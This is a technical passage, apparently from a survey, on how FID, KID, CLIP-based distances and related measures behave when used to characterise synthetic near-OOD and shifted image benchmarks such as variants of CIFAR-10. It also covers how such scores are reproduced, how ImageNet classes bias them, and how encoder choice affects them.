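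Real Inception features are not Gaussian either. They are never negative, and Bińkowski and colleagues found that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero. A low FID therefore shows that two sets have similar feature means and covariances. A near-OOD set could match CIFAR-10 on both and still consist of a few tight clusters, while CIFAR-10 varies smoothly.

### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed KID as an alternative that fits no Gaussian. It uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs, scoring the similarity of two feature vectors $x$ and $y$ with a function called a kernel:

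$$k(x, y) = \left(\frac{x^\top y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For $s$ images from each set, KID adds the average similarity within the first set to the average similarity within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets:

$$\text{KID} = \frac{1}{s(s-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{s(s-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{s^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

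The first two sums leave out the comparison of each image with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. If two sets come from the same distribution, KID is 0 on average and can be slightly negative. Between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets, KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images from each, while FID was still well above 0 with 10,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so researchers usually average KID over many small subsets.

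Multiplying out the cube shows what KID compares. For one feature, let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the differences between the two sets in the average value, the average square and the average cube. With unlimited data,

$$\text{KID} = 3\Delta_1^2 + 3\Delta_2^2 + \Delta_3^2$$

The average cube reflects skewness, which FID ignores. The table compares three distributions with a standard normal.

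| Distribution | Fréchet distance | KID formula |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 | 0.29 | 7.40 |
| -0.5 with probability 80%, 2 with probability 20% | 0 | 2.25 |
| -1 or +1 with equal probability | 0 | 0 |

KID detects the lopsided distribution in the second row, but it misses the even mixture, whose mean, variance and skewness match those of the normal. In general, a cubic kernel compares only moments up to the third (*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells*, 2026). A Gaussian kernel would detect the mixture. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated medical images, uses a Gaussian kernel because the resulting distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

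KID does not fix the other sources of error. In the resizing experiment, it rose almost in step with FID. It also depends on the same network, and *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) counts weak Inception features as a fault of both kinds of distance. But if the CIFAR-10 benchmark's near-OOD set also had a clearly lower KID than CIFAR-100, finite-sample bias could not explain its lower FID.

### Reproducing a reported FID

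To reproduce a score, a reader needs to know every choice that could change it. The second column shows how the maker of a CIFAR-10 near-OOD set might report these choices.

| Detail | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sample counts | All 10,000 near-OOD images left after filtering; 10,000 reference images drawn without repeats |
| Reference split | CIFAR-10 training set |
| Resizing | From 32 to 299 pixels, bicubic, same library and version for both sets |
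| File format | PNG, with no earlier JPEG compression |
| Feature network | Inception-v3 with a named file of weights; 2,048 features before the final layer |
| Estimator | Usual formula, with the straight-line extrapolation alongside |
| Repeated sampling | 100 random subsets of 8,000 images from each set, with random seeds published |

The split matters because a generator that copied its training photographs would get an excellent score against the training set. *FID calculation in PyTorch with proper image resizing and quantization steps*, by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, provides a software package that resizes images consistently. Users can look up a published score in the package by specifying the dataset, resolution and split.

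Intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing images with replacement and recomputes the score each time. *ORCA* (2026) is a good model for reporting them. It uses 100 resamples of 30,000 generated images against a fixed reference set, and its code comes with the features and random seeds, so others can reproduce the reported standard deviations exactly. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) bases its 95% intervals on only ten resamples, so the ends of each interval are close to the lowest and highest scores obtained, which makes them imprecise.

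A bootstrap also adds bias. In *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026), a generator scored 5.86 on its full set of 50,000 images, but the bootstrap interval ran from 6.03 to 6.22, which excludes that score. Because a bootstrap draws with replacement, each resample contains only about 63% of the original images, and fewer distinct images mean a higher FID. The interval's width is still a useful measure of random variation. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids duplicates, but the datasets being compared need subsets of the same size.

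None of these intervals accounts for random variation in training the generator. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same diffusion-type model 25 times on ImageNet and drew ten sets of images from each version. The standard deviation was about 0.4% of the FID between sets from one model and 1.3% between models. Resampling is enough to support a claim about one published set of images, but a benchmark maker who makes a claim about the method should also retrain the generators several times and report the spread. An example of such a claim is that adding LPIPS and MI terms to BigGAN produces images closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is.

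## Whether Fréchet Inception Distance measures appearance or meaning

Mukhoti and colleagues used FID to test whether their images look like CIFAR-10, regardless of what they show. But FID compares features from Inception-v3, which was trained to classify the objects in ImageNet photographs, so it also depends on which objects the two sets contain. This is a particular problem for a near-OOD set, because its classes are supposed to be new.

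### One step before the class scores

Inception-v3 ends with 2,048 feature maps, each with one activation for every position on an 8 by 8 grid. FID uses the average of each map:

$$f_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The network computes its class scores from these averages as $z = Wf + b$. The matrix $W$ has 1,008 rows, one per output, so at least 1,040 of the 2,048 directions in feature space have no effect on the scores. In principle, the features could therefore hold a lot of information about appearance that is unrelated to class.

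In practice FID follows the class scores closely. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) computed the Fréchet distance for snapshots of StyleGAN2 taken during training, once from the features and once from the class scores, and the two distances were almost perfectly correlated.

They also mapped which parts of an image affect FID. They fixed the statistics of 50,000 real and 49,999 generated images, added one more generated image, and calculated how strongly FID responded to each position in that image's feature maps. For FFHQ, a set of face photographs, the most influential regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the Inception network's top prediction was often an accessory such as a seat belt or a bow tie, and the heatmap highlighted where that object would be. For photographs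 of cats, which ImageNet does include, the heatmaps highlighted the animal much more.

### Lowering FID without improving the images

If FID depends on class predictions, matching the predictions for generated images to those for real images should lower it even when the images get no better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 real images had each ImageNet class as their top prediction. They then selected generated images so that each class had the same count as in the real set. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

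A stronger version started from 250,000 generated candidates (25,000 for a smaller set of dog photographs). An optimiser weighted the candidates to minimise the weighted set's FID, and the weights then served as probabilities for drawing 50,000 images. On FFHQ, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. The selected faces looked much like the original ones, although an improvement that large should be obvious. The highest-weighted and lowest-weighted images both included realistic and flawed faces, in about equal proportions.

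The table shows how much the Fréchet distance fell, as measured with features from other networks. The selection always used Inception-v3. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV was trained without class labels, and CLIP was trained on captioned images.

| Features | Drop after matching top predictions | Drop after weighted selection |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 8.4% to 11.3% | 42.2% to 72.3% |
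| ResNet-50 | 3.2% to 10.5% | 17.1% to 41.8% |
| SwAV | 0.4% to 3.2% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| CLIP | 0.3% to 2.1% | 4.3% to 11.1% |

The weighted selection would favour Inception-v3 whatever its features represented, because the optimiser minimised FID directly. A further experiment on FFHQ is better evidence that class is responsible. It matched only the identities of the $N$ highest-scoring classes for each image. FID fell quickly as $N$ grew, nearly to the level of the full optimisation, while the CLIP distance hardly changed. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

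KID does not avoid the problem. It fell by 87% to 96% after the weighted selection, although the optimiser had not used it.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generator whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite a human preference study by Sauer and colleagues (2021), in which Projected FastGAN tended to produce worse and less varied faces than StyleGAN2 despite a much better FID. They then compared versions of the two generators with roughly equal FIDs and similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP-based distance was much higher. Similarly, in *BRICS* (2023), Projected GAN had the best FID of the methods compared but the worst CLIP-based distance.

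### New classes in familiar-looking images

A near-OOD set can have a high FID just because its classes are new. Suppose one feature is 1 for every photograph of a truck and 0 for everything else. A tenth of CIFAR-10's images are trucks, so the feature has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. In a set without trucks, both are 0. The feature then adds $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.1$ to the distance, even if the same camera took all the photographs. If each of the ten classes had a feature like this, and the other set contained none of them, the features would together add 1.0.

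CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same collection of small web photographs, so much of the distance between them is probably due to their different classes. The near-OOD set's FID from CIFAR-10 is slightly lower than CIFAR-100's, which may mean that its images look more like CIFAR-10, or that they still contain features of CIFAR-10's classes, such as parts of trucks. In the second case, the low FID would be a reason to doubt that the set's classes are new.

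A benchmark maker could estimate how much class alone affects FID by computing it between two random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, and then between five of the classes and the other five. The increase would mostly reflect class. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) does something similar with medical scans, reporting each FID next to the distance between two batches from the same class and the distance between healthy and diseased scans.

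Shifted sets have the opposite problem. A high FID is supposed to show that the images look different, but it may partly reflect objects that are no longer recognisable. This is a real possibility because the calibration errors suggest that each network misclassified about half or more of the shifted CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10-C is a better comparison for the shifted set than CIFAR-100 is for the near-OOD set, because its corrupted images start from photographs of the same ten classes, although strong corruptions can also hide objects.

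As with JPEG compression, a high FID doesn't prove that people would notice the difference. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) applied almost invisible changes, such as a very light blur, to images from the diffusion model PFGM++. Their FID was then worse than that of images from StyleGAN-XL, an older type of generator. Using DINOv2 features reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Scrambled patches

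Mukhoti and colleagues described their near-OOD ImageNet images as patches of the original class arranged in an odd order. FID may be low for such images because it averages each feature map over all positions. If scrambling an image only moved its activations around the grid, every average $f_k$ would stay the same, and the FID between the scrambled and original images would be 0.

In a real network, each activation depends on a large area of the image, and cutting an image into patches creates new edges where the patches meet. The rise in FID therefore depends on how much the features rely on the arrangement of the whole image.

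Several experiments suggest that this reliance is limited:

- *Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018) shifted real photographs sideways, filling the gap with real content. FID stayed below 2, while LPIPS, which compares images position by position, kept rising.
- *Prediction of Scene Plausibility* (2022) compared sets of 4,300 images with plausible and implausible arrangements of objects. FID did not distinguish them, although sets this small could hide a minor difference.
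- *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) scrambled images in a way that preserves local patterns but not overall shape. VGG-16 still classified them well, while people struggled. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) puts the network's loss at slightly over 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores.

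The size of the patches matters. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the patches. A ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3 by 3 grid but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, where people kept 76%.

Their results also challenge Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' premise that ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture. The same ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away most of the texture, about as much as under the coarse shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outline of part of an object. The argument about patches applies to local shape as well as texture, but only if the patches are large enough to contain whole parts.

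None of these experiments measured FID on shuffled patches, so the claim that scrambling keeps FID low is an inference. A benchmark maker could easily test it by shuffling the CIFAR-10 training images with 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids and computing each version's FID to the originals. If one version scored about the same as the near-OOD set, an FID that low could come from images that are merely scrambled.

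Whether that would be a fault depends on what "looks like the training data" means. Scrambled trucks have the colours and textures of trucks, so a low FID is correct if only local appearance counts, but FID is the wrong measure if layout counts too. One alternative is sFID, a variant by Nash and colleagues (2021) that also uses features from an earlier layer, before the network averages over position. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) explains that this retains some information about where things are. Scrambled images should therefore do worse on sFID than on FID, relative to ordinary generated images.

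### Training with one network and testing with another

The LPIPS term in Mukhoti and colleagues' training used the features of VGG, another ImageNet classifier. The near-OOD generator may therefore have lowered its FID by matching features that VGG and Inception-v3 share.

A recent experiment shows how large such an effect can be. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of one ImageNet generator, each to minimise the Fréchet distance in a different network's feature space. They then measured the ordinary FID of each copy.

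| Network used in fine-tuning | FID afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 |
| MAE | 6.42 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 |

Fine-tuning with ConvNeXt halved the FID without using Inception-v3. Fine-tuning with DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP raised it, even though the images improved visually. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture, since Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks and the other three are transformers. Shared training on ImageNet labels could also contribute, as the ResNet-50 results above suggest. VGG is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, so either explanation is a reason to doubt that FID was independent.

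The effect on the near-OOD set was probably weaker than in this experiment. LPIPS compares individual images, whereas Yang and colleagues optimised the distance between whole sets. Their MI term also pushed the near-OOD images away from familiar classes. A Fréchet distance based on DINOv2 or SigLIP would be a more independent check. If the near-OOD set were still closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, shared features would be unlikely to explain the closeness.

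### What recent work has found in FID

Generated images can now have a lower FID than real ones. ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 to its training photographs, and Yang and colleagues reduced a generator's FID to 0.72. In their human study, a version with an FID of 0.77 still did worse than the real photographs. A synthetic benchmark can therefore have a lower FID to the training images than the real test images do without looking more real.

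Yang and colleagues propose dividing each distance by the distance for real validation images and averaging this ratio over six networks. Real validation images score 1 by definition. The generator with an FID of 0.77 scored 1.89, so its images were on average almost twice as far from the training set as the validation images were.

FID also changes with the choice of reference images. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models Against Multistep Diffusion* (2026) tested RAE, a generator trained on ImageNet, against three sets of real images with ImageNet's labels. One set, reLAIONet, is a new collection from the open web.

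| Reference set | Images | FID of RAE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 2.61 |
| reLAIONet | 25,252 | 10.79 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.86 |

The generator was the same each time, but the smaller sets would have produced higher scores anyway, and with 10,000 images the sample bias alone can be about as large as the increase. That bias would also help to explain why ImageNetV2, which was designed to resemble ImageNet, scored worse than the web images. reLAIONet also covers only 757 of the 1,000 classes. The comparison shows that an FID means little without its reference set, but not how much of the increase comes from the generator fitting the style of ImageNet's photographs too closely.

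The most direct answer to whether FID measures appearance or meaning comes from Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* They split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. If $T(x)$ is the point to which the Fréchet calculation moves a real image's features $x$, the contribution of a direction $w$ is

$$\text{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top (x - T(x)))^2\big]$$

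The full FID is the sum of contributions from 2,048 perpendicular directions. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and used CLIP and ImageNet's class weights to name the directions that contributed most.

| Direction | Share of FID | What changes along it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 24.0% | Cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object |
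| Next largest | 3.8% | Brightness, weather, indoor or outdoor setting |
| Third largest | 2.5% | Kinds of food |

FID thus combines differences in composition, lighting and class in one number. The directions' names are approximate, especially for the two smaller ones, and about 70% of the distance is spread over directions not in the table. The same method could be applied to a near-OOD set. If most of its FID came from directions associated with CIFAR-10's classes, the images could look very similar to CIFAR-10 despite a high score. If most of it came from lighting or colour, the claim that the images look like CIFAR-10 would be doubtful.

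The largest direction also explains why giving Stable Diffusion more denoising steps raised its images' FID to COCO, even though the images improved according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. Two thirds of the increase came from the images becoming simpler than COCO's cluttered scenes. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that extra steps lowered FID for two sets of faces but raised it for COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, whose images are more varied. For varied sets, FID depended more on whether the generated images covered the range of real ones than on how realistic each image was. The pattern also appeared with KID and DINOv2 features, though the study used only six datasets and one generator.

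This could have helped Mukhoti and colleagues' near-OOD set, because images pooled from 11 generator settings may cover more of CIFAR-10's variety than images from a single generator. A fair comparison would pool ordinary BigGAN images from 11 separately trained generators.

### Replacements and the case for keeping FID

Researchers have proposed replacing the network, the distance formula or both. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists DINOv2 features and CMMD, a kernel distance, among the main alternatives. The choice of network also needs to be checked, because *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) found almost no correlation with human judgment for any metric that used SimCLRv2 features.

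Most of these proposals aim to predict how realistic people find generated images, but a benchmark maker needs a measure of appearance that ignores class. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) comes closer because it describes images by their patterns at different scales and needs no trained classifier. Class can still affect it indirectly, since ships and frogs differ in colour and texture.

Two papers that criticize FID also defend some uses of it. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls automated metrics an essential, reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that large FIDs are quite reliable signs of failed training, and that FID improvements from small changes to one generator usually correspond to better images. They base part of this on conversations with people who have trained over 10,000 generative models. They think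 problems arise when researchers use FID to compare sufficiently different architectures or training methods.

The near-OOD set has a much lower FID to CIFAR-10 than SVHN does, which by that standard is good evidence that it is closer to CIFAR-10 in appearance or class. Its FID is only slightly lower than CIFAR-100's, and this is much weaker evidence because the generated images may be scrambled, while CIFAR-100 contains real photographs of other objects.

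## Combining distances from other feature spaces

A near-OOD set and a shifted set can have the same FID to CIFAR-10, the first because its classes are new and the second because its images look different. Combining FID, which uses Inception-v3 features, with distances from other encoders (networks that turn images into feature vectors) can help separate the two cases. Each distance still depends on what its encoder learned from its training data.

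### Why one number cannot describe two differences

Suppose a dataset differs from the training data by an amount $a$ in appearance and an amount $m$ in meaning. Measure A is $a + m$, and measure B counts meaning twice, giving $a + 2m$.

| Kind of set | $a$ | $m$ | Measure A: $a + m$ | Measure B: $a + 2m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shifted | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Far-OOD | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

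Measure A, which equals $a + m$, gives the near-OOD and shifted sets the same score. Adding measure B, which equals $a + 2m$, lets us calculate both amounts, since $m = B - A$ and $a = 2A - B$. A measure equal to $2a + 2m$ would add no information to A because it would always be twice A.

The weights that real distances give to appearance and meaning are unknown, but FID and KID probably weight them similarly when computed on the same Inception features. A second measure is useful only if it weights them differently.

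### Four distances from CLIP

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use CLIP. It has separate encoders for images and text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They rescale each vector to length 1 and compute four distances between the ID data and each OOD dataset.

The Fréchet distance and KID use the usual formulas on CLIP's image features and ignore class labels. The other two distances are class-aware. For an OOD image with features $z$, they are

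$$d_{\text{centroid}}(z) = 1 - \max_c z^\top \mu_c, \qquad d_{\text{text}}(z) = 1 - \max_c z^\top t_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average image vector of ID class $c$, and $t_c$ is the average text vector of that class's name in 80 phrases such as "a photo of a truck". An image counts as close if it resembles any one class. The dataset's distance is the average over its images. The paper also calls the centroid measure an angular distance, and some published averages exceed 1, so they may be angles in radians.

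To put the four distances on one scale, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier subtract each distance's mean over the OOD datasets and divide by its standard deviation. They then run k-means, which finds a chosen number of group centres that minimise the total squared distance from each dataset to its nearest centre. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and three groups, the result is:

| Dataset | Fréchet distance | KID × 1,000 | Centroid distance | Text distance | Group |
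|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.003 | 0.0 | 0.635 | 0.718 | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.159 | 0.2 | 0.809 | 0.789 | Near |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.323 | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.806 | Near |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.489 | 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.794 | Mid |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 0.513 | 1.5 | 0.817 | 0.780 | Mid |
| LSUN (scenes), resized | 0.525 | 1.6 | 0.863 | 0.805 | Mid |
| SVHN | 0.701 | 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.774 | Mid |
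| Textures | 0.670 | 2.0 | 1.065 | 0.823 | Far |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.638 | 2.1 | 1.147 | 0.834 | Far |

The test set's class-aware distances are well above 0 because individual photographs differ from their class average. A class-aware distance is therefore informative only when compared with the test set's distances.

### The disagreement over SVHN

SVHN's house numbers show how much the choice of measure matters.

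| Measure used alone | Position of SVHN among the eight OOD sets |
|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Farthest |
| KID | Joint second-farthest, with Textures |
| Centroid distance | Fourth-closest |
| Text distance | Closest |

Text distance alone would place SVHN's house numbers closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100's animals and vehicles are. With all four measures in standardised units, SVHN's average distance is about 1.8 from the iSUN and LSUN sets, 3.5 from Textures and Places365, and 3.9 from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so it joins iSUN and LSUN in the middle group.

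That result depends on using both kinds of distance. Running k-means on the published Fréchet distances and KIDs alone puts SVHN in the far group, where OpenOOD v1.5 also has it. Using only the two class-aware distances puts it in the same group as CIFAR-100. (These two clusterings are not in the paper.)

Datasets can therefore fall in the "mid" group for different reasons. The LSUN sets are moderately distant by the Fréchet distance and KID, whereas SVHN has an extreme Fréchet distance but low class-aware distances. Clustering reduces these measures to a single scale from near to far, which hides why a dataset is in its group. Benchmark makers should publish all four distances along with the group.

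The four measures are also not fully independent. The Fréchet distance and KID rank the eight OOD sets in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The Fréchet distance has a correlation of 0.52 with the centroid distance and only 0.07 with the text distance.

Class-aware distances also reflect more than meaning. By centroid distance, LSUN's scenes are closer to CIFAR-10 than Tiny ImageNet is, although Tiny ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, shows objects and animals. Image size might explain this. SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the usual versions of iSUN and LSUN contain images of about 32 by 32 pixels, and their centroid distances are all between 0.81 and 0.87. Tiny ImageNet's images are 64 pixels wide, and those in Textures and Places365 are usually larger. If CLIP received the images at these sizes, SVHN may seem close to CIFAR-10's classes partly because its images are equally blurry.

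### How stable the groups are

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the measurements with three CLIP image encoders of different sizes and four ID datasets. For the Fréchet distance, KID and centroid distance, the OOD sets ranked similarly under any two encoders, with a rank correlation of at least 0.83. The text distance was unstable, with an average correlation of 0.58. In one comparison the correlation was -0.33, meaning the order was partly reversed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier advise against using the text distance alone, and dropping it did not change the groups.

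The evidence for exactly three groups is weaker. They chose the number using the silhouette, which compares a dataset's average distance to the rest of its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A silhouette near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and 0 means the dataset is on the border between them. SVHN's silhouette for CIFAR-10 is about $1 - 1.8/3.5 \approx 0.5$. The mean over all configurations was almost the same with three groups (0.46) as with two (0.45). With four or more groups, at least one group always contained a single dataset.

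On ImageNet, the same procedure selected two groups. The near group contained NINCO and SSB-Hard, which OpenOOD v1.5 also classifies as near, and the far group contained the other six datasets. The mean silhouette was 0.50 with two groups and 0.48 with three, where iNaturalist, a set of species photographs, formed its own group. With the largest encoder, iNaturalist was alone in one group even when there were only two. That encoder's ranking of the datasets by centroid distance correlated at only 0.14 with the smaller encoders' ranking, although their rankings by Fréchet distance and KID agreed closely.

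The groups also depend on which datasets are in the comparison, because standardising measures each dataset relative to the others. Adding one very distant set makes the rest look more alike. The maker of a new synthetic set who wants to place it in a group should compute the means and standard deviations from familiar datasets first, then keep them fixed.

For CIFAR-10, a convincing near-OOD set would have a Fréchet distance no larger than CIFAR-100's 0.159. Its centroid distance should be well above the test set's 0.635, because a value near that would suggest the images show CIFAR-10's own classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test generated images this way, so such a test would need ordinary BigGAN samples as a control.

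### Separate levels for meaning and appearance

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates individual images separately on semantic shift and covariate shift, or change in appearance. Its benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), uses the thousand-class ImageNet as ID data and sorts about 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each type of shift.

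The method, language-aligned image decomposition, learns from text how to split CLIP's features:

1. Write a base text such as "a photo of a dog", a second text with a different class, and a third with the same class in a different style.
2. Encode all three with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Train a square matrix $W$ that transforms each vector $f$ into $fW$. The first half of the result is the semantic part and the second half is the covariate part.
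4. Apply the same matrix to the features of images.

For the semantic part, training minimises

$$L_{\text{sem}} = d(\text{base}, \text{new style}) - d(\text{base}, \text{new class}) + \alpha$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between semantic parts and $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. This pulls a dog in a new style towards the original dog and pushes a different class away. The covariate part has the opposite goal. A further penalty keeps $W$ close to a rotation, which rearranges the information in the features without discarding any.

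The semantic shift of a test image is the distance from its semantic part to that of its tenth-nearest ID image. Using the tenth-nearest image rather than the nearest makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual ID image. The covariate shift is calculated the same way from the covariate part, so its tenth-nearest ID image may be a different one.

Long and colleagues tested their split of CLIP's features into semantic and covariate parts by matching images to class names using each part alone. The full features classified 70.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, the semantic part 67.5% and the covariate part 7.3%. They conclude that the covariate part contains very little semantic information. But random guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%, so the separation is incomplete.

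The numbers of images in the four corners of the grid matter for synthetic benchmarks:

| | Lowest semantic shift | Highest semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest covariate shift | 472,201 | 898 |
| Highest covariate shift | 0 | 38,703 |

Extreme near-OOD and shifted sets belong in the two almost empty corners. Long and colleagues attribute the gaps to a correlation between content and style in ImageNet-21K. Incomplete separation would also contribute, because a new class would then raise both scores. Either way, real photographs provide few examples for checking the method in these corners, where a synthetic benchmark needs it most.

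SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, generated 5,000 images for each of the grid's 64 combinations. The prompts combine class names with 51 styles, such as papercut and film noir. The shift levels come from the prompts' text features, not from the finished images, so an image that doesn't follow its prompt still gets that prompt's level.

### What IS-OOD found about detectors

Long and colleagues ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a line to the AUROC across the levels of each shift. The table gives the change in AUROC points per level for four of the detectors.

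| Detector's score | Semantic, photographs | Covariate, photographs | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | +5.6 | -2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the class means | +3.5 | -2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Distance to nearest training features | +6.6 | -2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Size of gradients (GradNorm) | +1.3 | -0.6 | +2.9 | -0.7 |

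Most detectors improved greatly on photographs as the semantic shift grew. The softmax score gained about 39 points from the lowest level of shift to the highest. GradNorm gained much less, and Long and colleagues suspect that it responds to low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

Covariate shift made detection harder on photographs but easier on generated images for five of the eight detectors. The proposed explanation is that a mild change in appearance obscures the new class, while a drastic style itself marks the image as unusual. For the Mahalanobis score on generated images, one level of covariate shift helped detection slightly more than one level of semantic shift. A high AUROC on a synthetic near-OOD set could therefore mean that the detector responded to the style rather than the new classes.

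Detectors also did better on generated images than on photographs at low semantic levels, which Long and colleagues attribute to traces left by the generator. That comparison is rough because the levels for photographs come from distances between images, while those for generated images come from distances between text and images, so the same level may not mean the same amount of shift.

### Comparing one concept at a time

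A dataset-level distance can stay small while a few concepts change a great deal. Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) found this in *DriftScope* by comparing diffusion models before and after adaptation. For one method that removes nudity from a model's output, the FID between the old and new images was only 3.6 and the KID was 0.00002. They then used each model's images to build an average CLIP vector for every CIFAR-10 class, and classified real photographs by the nearest vector. Accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 18.9 points. Picking the worst of ten classes exaggerates the drop somewhat, but it is still large for such a low FID.

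To find which concepts had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries correspond roughly to visual concepts that people can recognise, such as a wheel or an animal's fur. The input features came from DINOv2. For concept $k$, the drift score is

$$\omega(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\varepsilon_k(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\varepsilon_k(x)]\big)$$

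where $\varepsilon_k(x)$ is the activation of the concept for image $x$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. A score of 0.5 means that the average activation has not changed. Scores near 1 mean that the concept has become much stronger, and scores near 0 that it has become much weaker.

Laria and colleagues generated images from 10,000 prompts with each model before and after adaptation, using the same random seeds. As a baseline, they compared two sets of images from one unchanged model with different seeds, and the scores stayed close to 0.5. After most adaptations, some scores moved towards 0 or 1.

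They compared two generated sets, but the method came from Bohacek and colleagues, who compared generated images with training data, which is closer to what a benchmark maker needs. For a near-OOD version of CIFAR-10, the baseline would be a comparison of two random halves of the training set. If concepts such as wheels and wings were as strong in the near-OOD set as in CIFAR-10, the images would still contain parts of CIFAR-10 classes, whatever their FID.

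The score can miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of the training images with an activation of 5, its average activation is 0.05, and if it disappears, the score falls only to 0.49. Each concept should therefore be compared with its own baseline variation. With thousands of concepts, some will cross any threshold by chance, so a second sample should confirm the largest changes.

### Sentence embeddings for synthetic text

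Makers of synthetic text benchmarks can compare datasets in a similar way. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Researchers often reduce the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP and plot the real and synthetic sentences in different colours. The plot can reveal duplicates or a missing topic, but overlap is not evidence that the sets match, because t-SNE and UMAP distort distances and the picture can change with the settings or the random seed.

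One way to test whether the two sets differ is to compute a kernel distance like KID between their original embeddings, shuffle the "real" and "synthetic" labels 999 times, and recompute the distance after each shuffle. If nine of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the unshuffled distance, the p-value is $(9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01$. As with the classifier two-sample test, a small p-value does not show how the sets differ. Sentence encoders usually learn to give similar embeddings to differently worded sentences with the same meaning, so the test may not detect a generator's characteristic phrasing.

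### Dependence on the encoder's training data

All these methods rely on an encoder to measure similarity. The three CLIP encoders in the stability check were trained on the same captioned images, so their agreement shows that encoder size has little effect on most of the distances, but it cannot show whether the training data matter. Repeating the grouping with DINOv2, or with a CLIP model trained on different data, would be a stronger check.

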